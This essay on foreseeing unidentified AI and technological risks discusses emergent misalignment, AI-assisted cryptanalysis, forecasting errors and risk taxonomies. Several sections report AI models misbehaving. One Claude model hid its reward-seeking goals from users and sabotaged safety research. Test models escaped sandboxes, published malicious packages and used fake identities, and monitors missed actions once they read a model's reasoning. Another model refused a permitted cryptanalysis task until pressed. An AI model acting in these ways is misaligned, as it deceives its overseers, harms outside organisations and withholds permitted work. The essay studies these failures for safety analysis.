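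Researchers have now seen some of this in real models. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, who directs the research group Truthful AI, describes an experiment at Anthropic. Researchers trained a version of Claude on coding tasks, some of which had loopholes that let it earn a high score without doing the work. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to coding. When a user asked about its goals, it sometimes wrote in its private reasoning that it really wanted as much reward as possible but that people would not like this answer, and then told the user that it aimed to be helpful and harmless. When the researchers let it work on real code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the research.

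| Prediction | Early source | Observed so far | Not observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines escape human control | Butler, 1863; Turing, 1951 | Models have entered outside systems during tests | A model holding on to control against human opposition |
| A machine pursues a badly specified goal | Wiener, 1960 | Models cheat on tasks to raise their scores | Catastrophic harm from such a goal |
| Intelligence explosion | Good, 1965 | AI does some research, including research on AI | Runaway growth in capability |
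| An AI hides its aims until it is strong | Bostrom, 2014 | A model trained on flawed tasks gave a false account of its goals | A model that passes every test and turns on people later |

The deception was crude, because the model wrote its plan where researchers could read it. Evans says that current models are not very good at controlling what they write down and what they leave out. He is unsure whether this will last. A model that successfully hid its aims would pass its tests, so the fact that researchers have not observed a treacherous turn is only weak evidence against one.

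This record is still better than that of most earlier technologies. In the historical cases, the first credible warning came between zero and 81 years after first use. Wiener's warning was specific enough to investigate, and it came decades before any machine could do much harm by pursuing the wrong goal. But some early writers get credit too easily. "Machines will take control" is so broad that many events would seem to confirm it, and people remember the writers whose predictions now look good.

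### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025 Jan Betley, Evans and colleagues reported a result that none of these writers had described. They took GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was normally helpful and honest, and fine-tuned it, meaning they trained the finished model a little more on a narrow set of examples. In each example a user asked for help with code, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as the researchers expected, but it also gave malicious advice, lied and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

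The researchers then changed the examples to find the cause. The broad misbehaviour disappeared when they removed the flaws from the code, and mostly disappeared when they kept the flaws but had the user ask for them for a computer security class. The effect therefore seemed to depend on the assistant deceiving a user who had not asked for anything harmful.

Experts had not predicted it. Evans told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory or argument that implied such a result. Before publishing, his team also asked people to predict the outcome of the experiment, and they did not expect this one. The survey was small, but it is better evidence than anything people said afterwards, when some readers claimed to find the result obvious.

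Evans suggests that training changes the personality of the assistant the model imitates. An assistant that sabotages code but is otherwise kind and honest would be a very strange character, and the text the model learned from would contain few like it. A generally malicious character also fits the examples of sabotaged code and is more common in that text. Evans does not regard this as a full explanation.

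Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the effect is predictable and that talk of an evil persona is misleading. Before fine-tuning several models, they recorded each model's internal activity on the training examples and on 822 ordinary questions that a model could answer harmfully, then measured how similar the activity was. After fine-tuning, the questions closest to the training examples by this measure tended to get the most harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average correlation between a question's distance from the examples and the harmfulness of the answer was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The researchers found no such pattern when they gave a model an evil character through instructions instead of training.

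This is good evidence about where the misbehaviour will appear, but weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted it in the first place, because the method relies on already knowing that such training makes models worse. Predictions for single questions are probably less accurate, since the researchers averaged harmfulness over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer of each model that gave the strongest correlation.

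Even measuring the effect is difficult. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) counts misbehaviour as emergent only if fine-tuning increases it, it appears outside the subject of the training, and it reflects a change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability. Two models that misbehaved at nearly the same overall rate did so in quite different ways. A developer who tracked only that rate could miss a change from tasteless jokes to sabotage.

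The effect has also appeared by accident. AI companies train "helpful-only" models to answer every request so that staff can measure how dangerous a model would be without safeguards. According to Evans, some of Anthropic's had developed some malice of their own. Staff were using these models to help develop the next ones.

Emergent misalignment is an unknown mechanism within a known category of danger, as nuclear winter was. Every serious list of AI dangers in 2024 already included misalignment. Unusually, researchers found the evidence first, by luck, and they still disagree about the mechanism. A lucky discovery was enough here because fine-tuning a model is inexpensive and the misbehaving model was in a laboratory.

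### Test models that entered real systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case and published a longer assessment.

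All four incidents happened during exercises in which a model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. One model identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. Another concluded that it had reached a replica of the whole internet, and stopped when it realised the internet was real. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

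Anthropic first treated these as operational failures, because the models had repeatedly described their surroundings as simulated. It later decided that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. In one experiment, researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through the incident and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies that saw the same computer outputs without the task history were much more likely to judge them real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue, and that the model pursued the task recklessly.

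Anthropic had seen both faults before. An earlier Claude model had talked itself into price-fixing in a business exercise after calling it unethical, and another had searched for users' credentials. But the company had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted limits. It therefore describes the incidents as more severe cases of known problems and says that its tests before release "did not anticipate them."

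That is mostly convincing. Wiener would have recognised a machine that pursues its assigned purpose without regard to the damage. But the severity of a danger also matters, and Anthropic had little basis for predicting it because it had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before the incidents. The company was also judging its own products, though it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

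Anthropic had a faint warning before it released Mythos 5. It had trained two versions, one with exercises that rewarded the model for giving up when a task was impossible within the rules. The version without these exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within normal variation and staff found that version more usable. Anthropic released that version and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

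When Anthropic later recreated the conditions in a simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. These rates may be too high, because the test is designed to provoke bad behaviour. The models were also correct that they were in a simulation, though the newer models could still be wrong about that outside a test.

A separate case is harder to blame on a mistaken setting, because the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access when it tested Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The model used fake identities to submit malicious code, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026). This dishonesty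 went further than the other four incidents, in which Anthropic had found no attempt at concealment.

The incidents also exposed a flaw in monitoring. Anthropic checked whether one of its automated monitors, an AI that reviews records of other models' actions, would have caught Mythos 5. The monitor flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions without the model's written reasoning but only about 1% with it, because the monitor also accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.

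### Forecasts that were too slow

People also misjudged how soon AI would become capable enough for such dangers to matter. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

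Todd forecast faster progress than most, but he expected AI to score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The largest miss was in research mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked proof in which its AI agents solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years ahead of that estimate.

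Todd thinks his early forecasts were too low partly because he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, since he could not tell whether the faster one would last. He also misread how scores rise on these tests, where going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

Other assessments rate the forecasters more favorably. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. On FrontierMath, forecasters expected 40% and the result was 40.7%. Their one large error was underestimating the result on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. A few people expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI reaching superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote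 the scenario, found that progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had described, and later raised this to about 75%. Todd and most other forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have much effect on employment or economic output.

"Almost everyone" is therefore a fair description of the past 18 months, but not of forecasting in general. The errors matter for safety because a government that expects a capability in 2054 will not prepare for it in 2026. Better forecasting would help with that, but it would not have helped with emergent misalignment, because someone would have had to imagine the effect before asking forecasters about it.

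### What a capability test can establish

AI developers rely heavily on capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do dangerous things. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. When researchers first tested GPT-4 Turbo on a certain kind of software flaw, it exploited 5% of the examples, and a company that stopped there would have thought the model nearly harmless. Another team gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% of the examples on the first attempt and all of them after several attempts.

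Developers hope that simpler abilities will appear before the dangerous ones and give an early warning. This works only if the simpler abilities do come first, and if developers run a test before the dangerous ones follow. Barnett and Thiergart see no guarantee of either. A single improvement in training could produce both kinds of ability at once.

Threats that evaluators have not imagined are even harder to test for. A test needs a task and a way to score it, so someone has to describe the danger first. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model that has also learned from genetic data and might notice biological threats that people miss. Its evaluators would not know what to ask. Extra training can sometimes draw out an ability that a model is hiding, but this requires examples of the ability, which evaluators would not have for an attack that no one has invented.

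Later tests support them. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. The tests measured ability, while the incidents that summer depended at least as much on what the model tended to do.

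The argument applies most strongly to tests with fixed questions. Researchers can also explore a model freely and follow up anything odd, which is roughly how Betley's team found emergent misalignment. They can find dangers this way that nobody has described beforehand, though they cannot show that none remain.

### Duties to look beyond the list

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, tries to make developers look for both known and unforeseen risks. It names four that every signatory with a sufficiently advanced model must assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also use a structured process to look for other large-scale risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Their evaluations must include open-ended testing for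 unexpected behaviour. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, developers must go through the whole process before every major deployment decision, such as releasing a model or significantly updating one.

*Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing the Code is voluntary and that companies may comply with the underlying law in other ways. It gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could begin enforcement. The 2026 incidents happened in testing, and a duty tied to deployment does little about harm that occurs earlier.

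AI companies' safety frameworks concentrate on named dangers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores them partly on how they look for unknown risks, and gives one framework only 10% on this measure. In that framework, the company praises its internal network of expert testers but does not commit to a process for finding new kinds of danger. The paper recommends that the company make this commitment and also look for changes within known categories. For example, a model that can handle much longer documents might learn a dangerous skill from the text it is given. The score is based on the company's written commitments, so its staff may search more widely than the framework requires.

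### How much the lists differ

Published taxonomies, or systems for classifying AI risks, disagree about what belongs on the list. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, reviews many of them and finds the choice of categories "fairly subjective". Chin's own six risks can be set beside the EU's four and the three that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats as agreed:

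| Danger | Industry consensus | EU Code | Chin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control or dangerous autonomy | Yes | Yes | Yes (sudden and gradual) |
| Harmful manipulation | No | Yes | No |
| Environmental harm | No | No | Yes |
| Geopolitical conflict | No | No | Yes |

Only half of these dangers are on all three lists. Larger comparisons show wider gaps. In 2024 Peter Slattery and colleagues at MIT compared 43 taxonomies of AI risk and sorted the risks into 23 kinds. The average taxonomy covered 34% of these, and the most complete covered about 70%. Their collection has since grown to more than 1,600 risks, and Grey and Segerie note that many do not fit neatly into one category.

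Ecologists have a method for estimating what two incomplete counts have both missed. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch a second batch and count how many are marked. The estimated total is the size of the first catch times the size of the second, divided by the number of marked fish in the second. If Chin's two kinds of loss of control count as one, the EU's list has four dangers, Chin's has five, and they share three. The estimated total is then 4 × 5 ÷ 3, or about 6.7 dangers, and the two lists together name six.

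That would leave less than one danger missing, which is far too low. The method requires the two lists to be independent, but Chin chose the three shared dangers because AI companies already test for them. When list-makers borrow from one another, their lists overlap more and the estimate of what is missing falls, even if nobody has found anything new. The method also counts only categories. Emergent misalignment would not have changed the result, because "loss of control" was already on both lists.

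## Can today's AI systems find dangers that experts missed?

People have also used AI to find dangers in cryptography and computer security that specialists had overlooked. None of these threatened humanity's survival, but they are good evidence that an AI search can find more after experts have looked.

### The weakness in HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a mathematical method for proving that a message or website is genuine. An international team that included Leiden University staff designed it to withstand future quantum computers, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). The US standards agency, NIST, was considering it as a standard, and it had survived two years of expert review.

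Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a faster attack on the cryptographic scheme HAWK. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Breaking the smallest version of HAWK had seemed to need about 2^64 steps, but the new attack needs about 2^38, which is 67 million times fewer. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, and nobody had put HAWK into use. Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme.

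One Anthropic researcher supervised the work, mostly by giving advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in HAWK's branch of cryptography. Several copies of Mythos did the mathematics. One copy rejected the crucial idea as unworkable, another found a way to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed.

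Cryptographers had already proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would permit an attack if someone could find it efficiently, but they did not know whether HAWK had one that could be found efficiently. They had therefore conceived of the danger and described a mechanism, and Mythos supplied the evidence. Its contribution is closer to recognising the Chicxulub crater as evidence of an asteroid impact than to Byron's first worry about comets.

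### A cipher that seemed too well studied

Anthropic's other result concerned AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's data. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers often study weakened versions with fewer. Mythos sped up the best known attack on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack is still completely impractical and does not affect the full cipher.

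At first the model refused, on the grounds that nobody could improve on the existing attacks because AES was the most studied cipher of its kind. The researcher had to tell it several times to look for something new and worth publishing. This pessimism probably came from what experts had written. That would be a serious weakness in a search for overlooked dangers, because some of them are dangers that experts confidently believe do not exist, as happened with the harm to unborn children at Minamata.

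Mythos took a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident it was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to check, because they could run it and see whether it worked. The cryptographer Matthew Green warns in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* that a model's apparent new result may not be real.

### RSA keys and software flaws

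RSA is an older method of encryption and digital signature whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with cryptographers, had found cheaper ways to forge signatures and factor keys in 1024-bit RSA, a short key length now used mainly in old systems (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports that computing costs fell by a factor of 3.5 and that a single forgery takes four billion requests.

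Specialists already considered these keys outdated, so DeepMind's agents made a known danger somewhat worse. Other findings may matter more. *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?* (Stone, 2026) reports that US agencies said in December that AI companies had disclosed weaknesses in "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies did not name the affected methods.

AI has found far more flaws in software, including the nearly one thousand in the Linux kernel, than in cryptographic mathematics. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found and exploited flaws in almost every program its staff had it examine. *Cybersecurity Alarms Grow Louder* describes how criminal hackers used a language model to find an unknown flaw in a widely used tool for administering websites.

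We can't tell from these successes how carefully people had searched each program beforehand. More is known about the earlier checks in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network whose design had been through threat modelling and a security review. Nobody had deliberately planted a way in, and the models had to find one without help. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped the last one. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

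AISI ran the models with their safeguards off, and a simulated network may be easier to enter than a real one. Still, anyone who had relied on the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to check this network would have concluded that it was safe, and the next generation of models would have proved them wrong. When an AI search finds nothing, that result may no longer be good evidence of safety a few months later.

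### Listing hazards and forecasting

Engineers look for dangers through hazard analysis, methodically listing the ways a plant, vehicle or product could fail. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), Qi, Zhao and colleagues used ChatGPT to analyse a car's automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. ChatGPT was too unreliable to do this alone. With careful human involvement it could potentially outperform experts, although its results were generally less comprehensive.

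*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that uses a language model to suggest how a new AI application might hurt someone. The researchers tried it with 42 people who were developing such applications and found that the participants became better at identifying harms on their own.

Both studies used models much weaker than those of late 2026, so they probably understate what AI can now do. Newer studies still face a scoring problem that better models will not fix. If examiners mark an AI's list of hazards against one that experts drew up, a danger the experts missed counts as the AI's mistake. To credit it, someone has to investigate every unexpected item, which is slow and expensive.

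Forecasts are easier to score, because events show whether they were right. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI system with crowds of human forecasters using the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities. A perfect score is zero, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The crowds did better, scoring 0.149 to the system's 0.179. Today's models may well do better than that system did, but better forecasts would mainly improve the estimates for dangers people have already identified.

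### Choosing experiments

Finding an unidentified danger would take research as well as analysis of a finished design. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of research ability, choosing which experiments to run. It used eight AI research problems, each with a numerical score. A model or a human expert decided what to try, and the same AI programmer ran the experiments for everyone. The best attempt by any of the 24 experts became the standard for each problem.

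Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard, reaching a comparable score in less than half the computing time. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert.

Jaffe and Sherburn also used an AI to label 540 of the models' final submissions for originality, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so the result counts less against the models. About 72% of the experts' submissions combined existing methods, 20% adjusted a standard recipe and 8% modified a known component.

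The models did worse when they could not see their scores. On four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0 was 1.12 times as efficient as the experts when it could see its score and 0.54 times as efficient when it could not. Four problems are too few to rule out chance, and the second comparison is unfair to the model because the experts could see their scores. Still, we would expect such a drop if the models depend on quick feedback.

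They were also worse than experts at deciding whether a result was real. The strongest human researchers first measured how much scores varied from run to run, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. In a search for dangers, this habit could produce false alarms.

In another test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. The accuracy of current models is about halfway between that of repeating the previous score and the limit set by random variation. If the present trend continues, models would close 90% of that gap by October 2030. This ability would be most useful for dangers too severe to test by experiment.

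### Choosing what to study

TasteVal supplied the problems, but Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, tested choosing a question separately from designing the study, using published work by the political scientist Jim Snyder as the human standard. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. 杨 (2026), in *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's designs beat Snyder's 93% of the time, and that only Claude Fable 5.1 was clearly better than Snyder at choosing questions.

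Better choices about which AI safety research to pursue might expose unknown dangers. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two safety research proposals and compared their answers with experts' preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of 92 pairs. The researchers estimated that another expert would agree on 77%. In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models and found two near chance and one below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*).

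With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points, so Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing. Human judgement was also less reliable than the 77% suggests. Estimated agreement between the experts was only 53% before they discussed the proposals. Baig and colleagues reached 77% by keeping only preferences that experts held strongly after discussion and pairs whose scores were far apart.

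TASTE rewards agreement with experts, which is a deeper problem with using it to judge whether AI could find what they miss. A model that had backed Szilard's chain reaction in 1933 would have done badly on a similar test judged by physicists. TASTE is better evidence on whether AI could take over the ordinary work of selecting projects.

Other tests suggest that models are poor judges of ideas. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), Ho, Liu and colleagues had 12 leading models assess the methods in 1,099 real research proposals, and the models were persistently too optimistic. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* finds that small changes in the set-up can reverse a model's verdict on whether an idea is new. If the same is true of dangers, a model could raise an alarm and then withdraw it because someone had reworded the question.

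*IdeaTaste* (2026) offers some evidence that a model's strangest ideas, the ones nobody else has had, are not its most valuable. The study gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with the papers that people published in 2026. In a blinded review, experts gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. The experts were predicting which proposals would succeed, so they may have undervalued a few good ones, but they would have had to be wrong about most of them for the strangest ideas to be the most valuable.

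### Carrying a whole project through

Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton tested AI on complete research projects. They gave a system built on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a reprint of a report from Nature, says the system ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck and caught some of its own fabrications. But it settled on a hypothesis too early and failed to go back when its method did not work. The papers' human authors scored its two attempts 2 and 1 out of 6.

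Epoch AI's staff tested AI models on their own work, and the best models met 65% of the requirements the staff would apply to an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing. An experienced colleague caught the mistake, but a model searching for unknown dangers might make a similar one where nobody knows what a normal result looks like.

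Newer models have improved unevenly. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. In research, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

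### Does easy checking explain the successes?

One explanation for this mixed record is that AI does well when somebody has specified what to examine and can check the answer. The results fit it fairly well:

| Task | Specified in advance | How people could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on HAWK | The scheme | Run the attack | New weakness |
| Attack on seven-round AES | The cipher | Nearly a month of study | Faster attack |
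| Entering AISI's network | The network | See whether the model gets in | 12 successes out of 12 |
| Choosing experiments | The problem and score | Read the score | 2.3 times the experts' efficiency |
| Choosing research questions | Only the field | No quick test | Most models failed to beat the human standard |
| Judging safety proposals | The two proposals | Ask experts | 60% agreement, against 77% for people |

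But the model found the AES attack even though it was hard to check. Being hard to check may therefore do more to delay people's trust in a finding than to stop an AI from making it.

A clear goal and a reliable measurement are not always enough, either. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The models could measure their progress and had thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Their best attempts produced 15% of the human technique's improvement. The test covers only one technique so far. Perhaps the task was harder than the HAWK problem because the models had no earlier proof from which to learn what kind of thing to look for.

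The record is also biased because it includes only the successes that people can recognise. If a model has already given a correct warning about a danger that nobody has confirmed, no study counts it as a success. The tests may therefore understate AI's ability on open-ended questions.

Parts of the search for unidentified existential risks could involve specific questions that are safe to test, even though the risks themselves may be neither specified nor safe to test. For example, once someone asks where CFCs go after they leave a spray can and what happens to them there, chemists can test much of the answer in a laboratory. The same is true of the lithium reaction that the designers of Castle Bravo overlooked. An AI that checked every material in a new technology and every assumption in its safety case might well catch mistakes like these. It would be less likely to notice a danger that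 arises from several technologies together, since nobody would have told it which combination to examine.

### The cost of false alarms

AI is cheap enough to run that it could examine far more technologies than people could, but people would still have to check its warnings. Anthropic says models already find so many computer security flaws that people struggle to confirm and fix them.

False warnings could add years of checking. Suppose an AI examines 10,000 new technologies, ten of which have a serious hidden danger. It detects nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. That gives nine real warnings and about 500 false ones, so roughly one warning in 57 is real. If each took two researchers a month to check, as the AES attack nearly did, checking them all would take about 85 person-years. If the AI wrongly flagged only 0.5% of the harmless technologies, there would be about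 50 false warnings, and checking every warning would take about ten person-years.

A government could afford either amount for a chance of finding nine serious dangers. The assumption that a month is enough is less realistic. A month might be long enough to find a mistake in a calculation, but not to confirm a harm that develops slowly, such as mesothelioma.

Past dangers could test AI's ability more directly. Researchers could train a model only on text from before 1974 and have it assess hundreds of industrial chemicals then in use, including CFCs. They would learn whether it identified the threat to the ozone layer and how many harmless chemicals it flagged. The model would be weaker than today's best because much less text existed then, so a failure would not prove that a current model would fail too. A success would be much more informative, provided the training data included no later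 text.

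## What would a superintelligence see that people miss, and what could it still miss?

Today's AI systems have found dangers mainly where people told them to look. A superintelligence would also be better than people at choosing where to look, and it could read everything published. Its advantage should be greatest for dangers whose evidence is already published but scattered across many sources.

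### Undiscovered public knowledge

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed a connection between two groups of medical papers. One group reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. The other reported that people with Raynaud's disease, whose fingers lose their blood supply in the cold, can have abnormally viscous blood. Neither group cited the other, and nobody had suggested in print that fish oil might help these patients. Swanson called such findings "undiscovered public knowledge". If A affects B, and B affects C, then A may affect C, but nobody will notice without connecting the two literatures.

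Researchers at Albany Medical College tested the idea on 32 patients. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports that six weeks of fish oil raised the median time before an attack in a cold test from 31 minutes to 47. In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, Swanson (1989) took an early report of the trial as support for the method. But the full paper found a benefit only in patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease. Reading had produced a good hypothesis, but an experiment was needed to show which patients it applied to.

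*Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996) describes six more examples. One linked magnesium deficiency to migraine through eleven indirect connections, and more than a dozen research groups later published supporting results. Another was a possible danger of the drug indomethacin. Some evidence suggested that it protected people against Alzheimer's disease, but Swanson and Smalheiser found indirect links suggesting that it could worsen patients' mental decline, and they alerted neuroscientists. They do not report how many of the connections they looked into led nowhere, so we can't calculate a success rate from the seven examples.

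Their software compared the words in paper titles, and an expert had to judge the matches. The medical database they used held 8 million records, which makes about 32 trillion possible pairs. Someone who spent a minute on each pair would need about 60 million years. A superintelligence could not consider every pair carefully either, but it could understand whole papers and dismiss useless matches far faster.

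*The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* (Davies, 1989) describes two kinds of hidden conclusion besides the chain from A to C. One is a refutation that nobody has connected to the claim it refutes, and the other comes from weak pieces of evidence that become convincing only when somebody puts them together. For example, the evidence that a safety claim is wrong may be in a journal that safety officials never read, and the early evidence of harm from a technology is often a few odd cases in different places. Nielsen points out that discoveries that are only moderately worrying on their own can be dangerous in combination, which he calls "scientific dysergy".

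### More ways to fail than people can check

Engineers usually look for single faults and obvious pairs of faults. A plant with 300 parts has 44,850 possible pairs of failed parts and about 4.5 million sets of three. An engineer who checked one set of three every minute would need about forty working years to check them all. A machine could finish the job quickly and move on to the 331 million sets of four.

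Even so, nobody could check every combination. Each of the 300 parts can either work or fail, so there are 2^300 combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A superintelligence would have to choose which ones to examine, and it could choose badly. It would have an advantage if it understood the plant well enough to rule out whole groups of combinations at once.

A superintelligence could also simulate accidents that nobody would want to stage, but a simulation includes only the processes somebody has put into it. The 1975 American study of nuclear war left out smoke, so discovering nuclear winter required somebody to ask what was missing rather than repeat the study's calculations.

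Some past mistakes were conceptual, and better reasoning might help more with these than faster calculation. British officials, for example, took the lack of research on BSE as reassuring. A system that checked what evidence supported that reassurance would probably have noticed the mistake.

### Why a superintelligence might make people safer

Bostrom argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that a superintelligence would be better than people at working out which policies lead to which results. He thought it could reduce or remove other existential risks, such as the use of advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he added that it could help governments avoid wars and counter new bioweapons "or other emerging dangers".

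Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to specialise in AI risk, warned in 2006 that people who underestimate AI might overlook both its danger and "our best hope of survival". Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that an AI smarter than humans could help to avert nuclear risks in the long term.

Both men were describing an aligned superintelligence, one that reliably pursues what people want. Yudkowsky has since become so pessimistic about building one that he and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI. The earlier argument was about what such a system could do if people managed to build it, so his pessimism does not contradict it.

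Yudkowsky also described the "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake", the mistake of assuming that a superintelligence will do something because it can. It could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but it would also need a reason to. Similarly, a system able to find hidden dangers might not look for them, or might not report what it found.

Most of these arguments concern known dangers. Some of the benefits would extend to unknown ones, since a system that could quickly develop treatments for new diseases would help protect people from a pathogen nobody had predicted. But this would work only if there were time to respond, so someone would have to find a danger that could kill everyone at once before it struck.

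### Sorting dangers by what it takes to find them

How much a superintelligence could add depends on what people lack to foresee a danger. The danger may follow from facts already published, or finding it may require a new measurement. It may depend on how a chaotic system will develop, or on the choices of people who are trying to be unpredictable. It may also involve concepts or physics that nobody knows yet.

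| What finding the danger requires | Past example | What more intelligence could add | What it could not replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from published facts | Nuclear winter; CFCs thinning the ozone layer; the basic case against mirror bacteria | Connecting the facts sooner | Facts missing from the record |
| A new measurement or experiment | The lithium reaction in Castle Bravo; the Antarctic ozone hole | Choosing what to measure | The measurement |
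| Predicting chaotic or strategic behaviour | Whether a particular crisis ends in war | Better odds | Certainty about the outcome |
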